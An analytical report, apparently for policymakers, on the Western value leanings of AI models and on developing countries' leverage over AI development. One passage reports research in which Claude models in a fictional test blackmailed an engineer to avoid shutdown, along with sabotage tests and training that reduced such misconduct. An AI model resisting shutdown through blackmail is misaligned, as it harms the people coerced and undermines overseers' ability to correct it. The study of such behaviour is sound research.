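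On most questions, Claude's answer was also more extreme than any country's average. This is partly because a national average combines people who disagree, so it seldom comes near either end of the scale, while a model can answer 10, the very end, as many individual Germans do. Pourdavood also chose the questions on which countries differ most, which makes the distances larger than they would be on a question such as the importance of family.

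Other studies find a similar leaning in other companies' models. A widely cited 2024 study by Tao and colleagues found that five GPT models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that telling the later models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to that country's values for 71 to 81 per cent of countries, but did not remove their default leaning towards Western values.

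*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three frontier models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, on personal dilemmas in ten countries. On average, their advice put the individual ahead of the family or community more than local survey answers did. The gap averaged 0.76 points and was widest in Nigeria, at 1.85, while India's was 0.82. In Japan the advice was more traditional than local survey answers, apparently because the models relied on a stereotype of the country.

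### Asking in another language

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model gives Egyptians, for example, answers closer to their own views when they write in Arabic. It used 101 survey questions in seven languages and covered 13 groups, such as Arabic speakers in Egypt and English speakers in Kenya. Distance was measured much as in the example above. A positive number in the table means that the change in the question brought a model closer to the group's views than its ordinary answer in English.

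| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Model plays a person from there | Model predicts that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language shifted the answers by 0.10 to 0.14 on average, but for three of the four models it moved them slightly further from the views of people who speak that language. Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did equally well when asked to answer as the person. The training text therefore contains more information about other countries' opinions than the models use when they answer as themselves. Even so, the best predictions closed only about a fifth of the original gap.

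In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages rather than answer questionnaires. The passages covered 14 topics, such as immigration and AI regulation, in 16 languages. For each topic, a model wrote some passages in favour, some against and some meant to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two kinds. Of the variation they could trace to language, topic or model, language accounted for 62 per cent and the choice of model for only 12 per cent. A user may therefore notice less difference when switching from an American model to a Korean one than when switching from English to Greek.

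No language was consistently more conservative or liberal than another, and the pattern matched the speakers' cultural values no better than chance. Language also had a small effect compared with wording, since rephrasing the request within one language produced 88 per cent of the variation. The study used only one set of translations, so some of the apparent effect of language may come from how the requests were translated.

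Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a model's moral judgments changed with the language, but the changes did not reproduce the real differences between countries. The model's judgments fit those of rich Western countries best. A model may therefore answer differently in Hausa without answering more like a Hausa speaker.

A model's tone can also vary by language. Anthropic studied 309,815 real conversations with its model Claude in 20 languages, adjusting for differences in what people asked and how. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more politeness, humour and praise, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often corrected details and asked for evidence. Two people with the same business plan could get encouragement in Hindi and criticism in Russian. The company does not know the cause, or how much of the difference its users would want. A gentler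 style may serve Hindi speakers well if they prefer it, but a founder who is never told that the plan will lose money is getting worse advice.

### How far to trust the questionnaires

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the 2024 study of GPT models with 12 models, most of them small. They asked each question many times, varying the wording and tone. In 49 of 117 cases (42 per cent), the combined variation in a model's answers between repeated runs and between rewordings was larger than the differences between models. Switching to a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on a standard map of cultures, comparable to the distance between countries.

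A Llama model refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) adds that direct questions often produce neutral or cautious replies that hide a model's preferences, and recommends using dilemmas instead. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) finds that even when a country prompt works on average, the answers vary far less than real people's do.

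These criticisms rule out precise claims, such as that one model is more Dutch than another, but they weaken the broad finding less. Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise with the differences between models, and if all the models lean the same way, those differences will be small even when every model is far from Pakistan on the map. In their results, all ten models that could be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half, where most rich Western countries are. Studies of advice and open-ended writing, which do not depend on a model choosing a number, also find shared leanings.

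### Does it matter what the document says?

A government that wants to change a model's values might start by asking for changes to its specification, but this is worthwhile only if the specification affects what the model does.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Older Claude models were given a fictional test in which an AI about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer over an affair. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs that behave well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had applied what it learned to a new situation.

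In another experiment, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which reduced its own misconduct in such tests to about zero. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution; without it, the misconduct rate was 19 per cent. Training on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in similar tests reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, but adding the reasons for the good behaviour brought it down to about 3 per cent.

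Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can end up with different values if they are first trained on documents about different specifications. This matters to a foreign ministry because it means that changing the text of a specification can change a model's values.

Other results are less favourable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about good and bad AI behaviour tended to disappear after later reasoning training and did not carry over to realistic tests. Those documents were not a specification, so the result does not directly contradict the other two. But Lindsey (2026), discussing Anthropic's own work in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character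 often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested blackmail and sabotage, which nearly every culture condemns. It may be harder to change how a model talks about religion or marriage, because the training text is full of strong opinions about them. GPT-3 already had a Western leaning in 2020, years before OpenAI published a specification, so the leaning must come at least partly from the text or the raters. Pourdavood argues that a constitution written in the same culture as most of the text may reinforce the leaning. His study cannot show how much the constitution adds, because it did not include a version of Claude trained without one. An amendment to the constitution could still be worth winning, but a country would have to test the model to see whether the amendment had changed anything.

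### Asking the public

Developers have also asked ordinary people what they want. In 2025 OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of a series of sensitive requests. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time with a model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some proposed changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest.

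About a third of the participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of roughly 37 for each of the other countries. All participants had to be able to read English, which excludes most Indians and Mexicans and favours the educated. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. Countries also differ on these subjects, so the overall agreement is little evidence of agreement on the hardest cases. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.

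Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write, and found it less biased on several measures than a version trained on the company's own principles. For *What 81,000 people*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask 80,508 Claude users about their hopes and worries. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs discussions in which people hear other views before giving their own, and its *Democracy and AI* describes six of these in 2025.

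| Consultation | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | About 1,000 people in the United States | An experimental model |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic's interviews, December 2025 | 80,508 users in 159 countries | A report on what users want |
| CIP, 2025 | More than 10,000 people in over 70 countries | Findings that companies and governments can use |

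The largest consultations had the least direct connection to a model's rules. Anthropic's interviews reached far more countries than OpenAI's survey, but they included only people who already had a Claude account and asked about their hopes rather than asking them to settle a rule. Several teams that OpenAI had funded to experiment with public input found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day", so a single survey soon goes out of date.

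In each case the organiser chose the questions, and no participant could require a company to act on the answers. The companies have some reason to keep the final decision, because a person who ranks answers one at a time does not see what happens when a model responds in the same way to millions of people, for example by writing political messages tailored to each voter. This would justify rejecting particular proposals and giving reasons, but it does not explain why developing countries have no formal part in the decision.

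### Building a model or borrowing one

A country that dislikes the available models can train its own. In 2025 the Indian government chose Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, to build one from scratch. In South Africa, Lelapa AI has trained InkubaLM, a small model for five African languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. Continuing to train someone else's open-weight model on local text is much cheaper. Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre coordinates, builds on Meta's Llama. AI Singapore's SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has used Llama, Google's Gemma and, since late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen.

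Training on local text improves a model's grammar and its knowledge of local food, laws and history, but does not guarantee that the model will express local values. Nguyen and Ahmad cite earlier work by Naous and colleagues, who found that even models trained only on Arabic tended to give Arabic answers set in a Western context. The main advantage of a regional model is that people in the region can choose the raters and write the specification. *LKValues* (2026) attempts something similar for Sri Lanka by aligning models with the country's social values, though someone still has to decide which Sri Lankans' values to use in a country where Sinhalese and Tamils fought a civil war for 26 years.

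The evidence suggests that Chinese open-weight models do not offer an alternative to Western values, at least on personal and social questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that US values persist in Chinese models, although an earlier comparison of four models found the Chinese ones more collectivist. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, all four Chinese-made models fell in the same half of the map as the Western ones.

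*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to a survey covering 29 European countries and Israel. On a scale from 0 to 1, China's DeepSeek V4 scored 0.61 for agreement with the respondents, slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.58. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.75. The researchers questioned the models only in English, which may have made their answers more alike. The most likely explanation for the similarity is that Chinese developers train on much of the same web text as American ones.

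On Chinese politics, however, Chinese models commonly follow the government's line, for example by refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or by repeating its position on Taiwan. A Kenyan company that adapts one may thus get fairly Western advice about marriage along with official Chinese views on Chinese politics. The company can remove the official views with some effort. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions. The Western leaning is harder to remove because it is spread through everything the model learned.

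### Are there Global South values?

Developing countries have agreed on what they want from trade and technology far more often than on how people should live. South Africa has allowed same-sex marriage since 2006, and Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay also allow it. Uganda passed a law in 2023 that punishes some homosexual acts with death. All five belong to the G77, so a model could not give the father in Pourdavood's example one answer that expressed the group's values.

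People's values also differ in ways that do not follow the line between rich and poor countries. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey into five types, the largest being the "curious idealists", at 37 per cent. Region still matters, since the "quiet conformists", at 24 per cent, are most common in South and Southeast Asia and parts of the Middle East. But this type scores low on every value in the survey, which may partly reflect how people in those regions use the answer scale. The models came closest to the smallest type, at 10.5 per cent, whose members value power and independence. This does not fit easily with the studies that place models near Germany, and the difference shows how much the result depends on the questionnaire.

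Wightman and colleagues summarise a dispute over how much nationality explains people's values. Fischer and Schwartz argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues replied in 2021 that nations shape values more strongly than demographic groups or world religions do. In their own European data, Wightman and colleagues found that country alone explained about as much of a person's agreement with the models as 15 personal characteristics together. People who were richer, better educated and from western Europe agreed most with the models. If the same pattern holds outside Europe, a lawyer in Lagos may find a model's advice more agreeable than a farmer in rural Poland does.

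Developing countries share the same position, in that other people have made most of the choices about the AI models they use. This is a sound basis for demanding a part in the decisions, but a developer cannot determine from it which values to put into a model.

### Rights, states and persons

One answer is to build every model on universal human rights. Claude's early principles drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and OpenAI lists human rights among the limits that apply wherever its models are used, ruling out help with persecution or mass surveillance. The usual objection is that these are Western values under another name, but many people in developing countries disagree. In February 2026, the Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* reported on two days of meetings in New Delhi that brought together nearly 50 academics and campaigners from those countries and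 approached AI governance through human rights. The organisers chose the participants, so the meetings do not establish what their populations think, but they do show that support for human rights extends beyond the West.

A stronger objection is that rights leave most questions open. Although they would stop a model from helping the father report his son to the police, they do not settle what the father should say at dinner, because freedom of religion protects his beliefs too. Someone has to interpret the principles, and a company currently does so.

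The second answer is that each state should decide for its own territory, as states do with schools and broadcasting. In a democracy, voters can replace a government whose choices they dislike, and any government knows local law better than a developer in California. The weakness is that a government that speaks for a culture can use that position to control what people read, as some did during the campaign for a new information order.

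The third answer is to let each person choose. A model could ask the father about his faith and advise him accordingly. This allows for disagreement within every country, but it requires the model to find out what a person believes. If it guesses from the country, it may stereotype a liberal Nigerian, much as the models stereotyped the Japanese. A model that always agrees with the user is also a poor adviser. The father's choice also affects his son, who might ask the same model the same question and get the opposite advice. Personal choice therefore needs limits that protect other people, and human rights are the most widely accepted source of those limits.

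A government can be more or less tolerant than its citizens. In a national survey behind the 2016 report *Progressive Prudes*, about seven in ten South Africans considered gay sex wrong, although the constitution had protected gay people from discrimination for twenty years. About half thought gay people should have the same rights as everyone else, so some people held both views. An AI model that followed the majority's moral opinion would give different advice from one that followed the law. In more repressive countries, the state may be less tolerant than its citizens, and people may be afraid to say what they think in a survey.

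A developer therefore has good reason to treat a government's request as evidence of what the government wants, and to look separately for evidence of what its citizens want. It can accept a ministry's curriculum or spelling without much inquiry, but a request to leave out criticism of the president or to condemn a minority deserves far more suspicion. Under OpenAI's disclosure rule, users would at least see that part of an answer had been removed to comply with the law, but a government that runs its own version of an open-weight model does not have to disclose such removals.

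## What decided the earlier outcomes, and what leverage exists over AI

Developing countries won the most in four of the ten campaigns below: satellite orbits, ozone, drug patents in 2001 and flu viruses. In each, richer countries or their companies needed something from the developing countries.

| Campaign | Demand | What the coalition could withhold | Who could walk away | Money attached | What lasted |
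|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News order | More balanced news flows | Very little | The United States and Britain, which did | A small aid programme | The aid programme |
| Satellite orbits | Reserved positions | Acceptance of shared frequency rules | Nobody, without risking interference | None | The reserved positions |
| Technology-transfer code | Limits on licence terms | Approval of contracts at home | Western governments | None | No code |
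| Seabed mining | Compulsory sale of technology | Secure legal title to the minerals | The United States, which did | Finance for the Enterprise, dropped in 1994 | Reserved sites |
| Ozone | Money and technology | Restraint in using CFCs | India and China, until they joined | $3.9 billion paid out by 2025 | The fund |
| Drug patents, 2001 | Confirmed right to override patents | Consent to a trade round | Either side, at the cost of the round | None in the text, though AIDS funding followed | The declaration |
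| COVID-19 waiver | Suspension of intellectual property rules | Very little | The opponents, who could wait | None | A vaccine exception until June 2027 |
| Flu viruses | Vaccines and money for samples | The samples | Indonesia, which did for a time | $28 million a year at first | Contracts with companies |
| Genetic data | Payment for using sequences | Nothing already published | Companies | $7,085 by October 2026 | A voluntary fund |
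| Internet | International control of the root | Very little | The United States, by keeping the existing system | A few million euros | An annual forum |

### Six explanations

In *Structural Conflict* (1985), the American political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that developing countries are vulnerable to world markets and therefore want rules under which governments, not markets, decide who gets what. Power limits how far they succeed, because "powerful states can destroy regimes that are antithetical to their interests" (Krasner, quoted in Keohane 2010, *Stephen Krasner*). This view fits the news order well but the 2001 drug declaration badly, since *Reframing the issue* (Odell 2006) credits that result to "a coalition lacking obvious power". Krasner also allowed that established rules persist when states have no alternative, which would explain the orbital positions. But the theory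 then depends on who has an alternative, and the side that has one is not always the weaker side.

Patents moved to the trade talks through forum shifting. Developing countries have shifted forums too. *Regime Shifting* (Helfer, 2004) describes how they took patent disputes to bodies closer to their own interests after 1994. But they won the drug declaration at the WTO, the forum that rich countries had chosen. A forum can also stop being useful to one side once the other starts winning there. According to *U.S. Proposal for IP Chapter for TPP* (2012), the United States looked elsewhere when the multilateral system became hostile to its plans for stronger intellectual property rules.

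A large, united coalition helped in Doha, where the Africa Group led more than 80 countries that held together under pressure, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *WTO Declaration on TRIPS and Health*. But the more than 100 countries that backed the COVID-19 waiver got less, while Indonesia started the flu negotiations almost alone. *Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) argues that an organisation's rules can help or hinder a coalition. When decisions require consensus, for example, a coalition can block them, but so can its opponents.

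Agreement can become a goal in itself. For *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment*, Morin and Gold (2010) interviewed 54 people about the 2003 system for exporting generic drugs. They conclude that the parties, not wanting to look uncooperative, accepted a procedure they privately considered unworkable. A three-quarters majority could have reinterpreted the patent rules, but no country asked for a vote.

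The demand behind the drug declaration was also narrow. *Patents and pills, power and procedure* attributes this to developing countries' lack of power to rewrite the agreement. The ozone fund is the counterexample, because it was neither narrow nor cheap and has lasted 35 years. Health activists in rich countries helped win the drug declaration. Similar groups supported the COVID-19 waiver, as did the US government in part. But Fischer, Vitale and colleagues judge in *Intellectual Property and the Politics of Public Good in COVID-19* that the final agreement did little for access to vaccines.

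Domestic capacity mattered most after a victory, as when India's drug companies used a legal right to make medicines. But it does not explain who wins, because countries without satellites still won orbital positions.

What the coalition could withhold fits the table better than any of these six explanations, but ten hand-picked cases cannot prove that it decided the outcomes. Leverage is easier to see in a campaign that succeeded than in one that failed. The cases are also not independent, since the debt crisis weakened several campaigns at once. Low cost may also explain the four successes, which cost rich countries fairly little compared with what they stood to lose. However, the internet fund would also have been cheap, and it failed. A share in frontier AI would cost far more than any of them.

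### Cobalt and other minerals

DR Congo, one of the countries that linked minerals with AI at the UN, mined about three-quarters of the world's cobalt before it restricted exports. It banned exports in February 2025, switched to quotas eight months later and imposed a second ban on 30 November 2026, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

The restrictions worked for a time. Silverado's *Data Dashboard* puts the price of cobalt at $21,700 a tonne in February 2025 and $51,900 that December. Congo shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, against more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. The 2026 shipments would be worth about $3.2 billion at the December price, and the 2024 shipments about $3.1 billion at the February price, so Congo could earn roughly the same money from less than half as much cobalt. This is only a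 rough estimate, because Congo mostly exports a cheaper, semi-processed form. But by November, the price of that form had almost halved from its April peak.

Buyers had alternatives to Congolese cobalt. Indonesia supplied more cobalt in 2025 than Congo exported, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), so one G77 member gained from another's restrictions. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says cobalt-free batteries are spreading fast. The Congolese government also has more control over exports than over mining. Chinese companies own or hold stakes in 15 of the country's 19 major cobalt mines, according to the Payne Institute's *A Strategic Framework for U.S. Engagement in Africa’s Critical Minerals*. IISD's *Commodity Profile Cobalt* (2026) attributes a third of world output to one of these companies, CMOC.

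Cobalt is also a poor choice for bargaining over AI. Most of it goes into batteries, so a shortage would hurt carmakers long before it hurt OpenAI. Congo's regulator gave low prices as the reason for the new ban, and nobody has yet tried to exchange cobalt for access to models or chips. Data centres need a lot of copper, and Chile, Congo and Peru mine nearly half the world's supply. But these countries could not cut off AI companies without also cutting off everyone who builds houses or power lines.

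China has much stronger leverage because it refines minerals as well as mining them. It supplies over 90 per cent of the world's refined rare earths and refined gallium, which is used in some chips. In 2025 it restricted rare earth exports, and that July the United States lifted limits on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to restore supplies.

*Africa’s mineral export bans are only the opening bid* (Adegoke, 2026) recommends that African governments use export bans to attract refineries. A refinery costs between 20 and more than 150 per cent more to build outside the established centres, but Western governments may pay a premium to depend less on China. *Africa has critical minerals but needs a unified strategy* (ISS Africa) recommends that the African Union coordinate the negotiations, but governments tend to bargain alone (cafradar, *Fragmented Leverage*). Under a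 partnership that Congo signed with the United States in December 2025, American investors get the first chance to bid for certain projects (ABC News, *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries*, 2026).

### Users and markets

AI companies want users in large developing countries. In February 2026 Sam Altman said 100 million people in India used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had already offered Indians a free year of one of its paid plans, which shows that it was eager to have them as users and that most of them were paying little.

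Governments have some leverage because they can block a chatbot, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with xAI's Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent. Both countries restored access within a few weeks, after xAI promised safeguards. Regulators in Britain and the EU were also pressing the company, so the two countries were not solely responsible for the change, but this is the clearest recent case of developing countries changing how a foreign model behaves.

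The threat of a ban is weaker when it comes from a small market, which a company can do without. A ban also hurts local users and businesses. In March 2024 India told companies to get permission before releasing untested models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later, after Indian start-ups objected. A regional ban would be harder to ignore than a national one, if governments could agree on what to ban.

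### Data and the people who label it

Developing countries can still withhold unpublished data, such as hospital records or recordings of languages with few websites. Latam-GPT, the Latin American model, relies on this kind of control. Sharma and Munga (2026) report in *South-South AI Collaboration* that more than 30 institutions share data for it under licences that specify the permitted uses, and that they keep control of what they contribute. The shared collection exceeds eight terabytes. A foreign developer that wanted this material would have to negotiate for it, but could often do without it, because a model can be very capable even if it is weak in a language such as Quechua.

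The workers who label data have less bargaining power than their importance suggests. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyans who classified violent and abusive text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama earned less than $2 an hour. Outsourcing companies can move such work from one poor country to another. After content moderators in Nairobi sued Meta and began to organise, the work went to Ghana. Common minimum standards across African countries would make such moves harder, but developers could still use AI models as raters or hire doctors and programmers instead.

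### Sites, votes and rival suppliers

Companies need land and electricity for data centres, so host governments can set conditions. After a Chilean court questioned the effect of a planned Google data centre on water supplies, the company said it would redesign the project to use air cooling. But developers can choose among many sites. And about 600 million Africans have no electricity, so few African governments could offer a developer a gigawatt of power without angering voters.

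The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a G77 member rich in money and energy, has gained the most from competition between suppliers. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. A year later the Emirati and American governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE got American chips by giving up some of its freedom to buy Chinese ones, so it can use this leverage fully only once. Poorer countries can also play suppliers off against each other, but a government with no money to spend will mostly choose between free downloads and discounts.

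Votes are the only resource the coalition fully controls. The G77 could, for example, refuse to support the institution proposed in the Call for Control if that institution offered developing countries nothing. The institution's supporters could then try to set it up elsewhere, as the signatories of the Paris declaration have done with their common testing framework. The G77 has not yet made its votes on AI safety conditional on money or access.

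Developing countries might one day have the kind of leverage India and China had over ozone. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous training runs, a company could try to move its computers to a country outside the agreement, so the two powers would need that country to join. No such agreement exists now, and hardly any developing country could host a frontier training run. Threatening to host one would also put the country's own people at risk.

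### How AI differs from pills and refrigerators

The owner of an AI model in the cloud can cut off a foreign user in minutes, whereas a factory that makes generic drugs keeps working after a diplomatic quarrel. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also warns that a supplier could degrade the service or withhold its best models. A promise of access to AI therefore needs continuing enforcement, unlike a shipment of machinery.

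A few firms hold the know-how for advanced AI, as a few did for CFC substitutes, but the cost of catching up is rising much faster in AI. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025. The Indian company SRF could take many years to develop its own refrigerant and still find buyers, but a laboratory that took as long to reproduce a 2026 model would find none because the model would be obsolete.

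Open-weight models, by contrast, cross borders without a treaty or a fund. They have given developing countries more usable technology than the UNCTAD code did. But a downloaded model does not come with the training data or the engineers' experience, and some licences restrict its use. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to oppose the release of models that could help people make weapons. The supply could then stop just as the models became most valuable.

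Speed may be the hardest difference to overcome. The system for exporting generic drugs was first used almost six years after the Doha meeting. An agreement that guaranteed access to a particular AI model would be out of date before most parliaments had ratified it. A better agreement would define access relative to the frontier, for instance as a model no more than six months behind the best one on sale, but the parties would then have to agree on how to measure the gap.

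### Smaller groups or one large bloc?

Given this speed, smaller groups may achieve more than the G77. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) examines 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN and the Pacific trade forum APEC. It finds that these organisations often pursue the same goals by different means, and argues that their rules can work together without being identical. ASEAN deals with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time, while the African Union is building its own institutions. However, the study covers what governments wrote, which may differ from what they did, and the G20 and APEC include the United States.

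Cooperation among developing countries is already producing some shared resources. South Africa's national computing centre serves researchers across southern Africa, and Brazil's AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House. India pays for a pool of about 18,000 AI chips that start-ups and researchers can use at subsidised prices. Companies that benefit give the government a stake of roughly 2 to 4 per cent in return. Sharma and Munga think other countries could copy this arrangement through regional pools, even if they cannot spend as much as India.

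Earlier cooperation of this kind had mixed results. Brazil taught African countries the farming methods that had transformed its own savannah, but in some places these damaged the soil and used too much water. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then adapted them. AI systems are likely to need similar adaptation. A crop-advice system built for Brazilian soy farms would need local data and people able to correct it before it could help a Zambian smallholder.

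None of these projects comes close to the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues report that large AI supercomputers in the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025. India's pool is less than 2 per cent of that, even if all its chips are as powerful as H100s. Like Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to pool their resources. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But many of those researchers already work for American companies, and a shared project would have to persuade them to leave.

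The strongest argument for a large bloc is that the ozone and flu agreements also covered small countries with nothing to withhold, whereas the Emirati deal for American chips gave nothing to Chad. Small groups are better suited to building models and sharing computers, and a few large countries will probably have to do the hard bargaining. But a country like Chad still needs a wider coalition to share in what they win.
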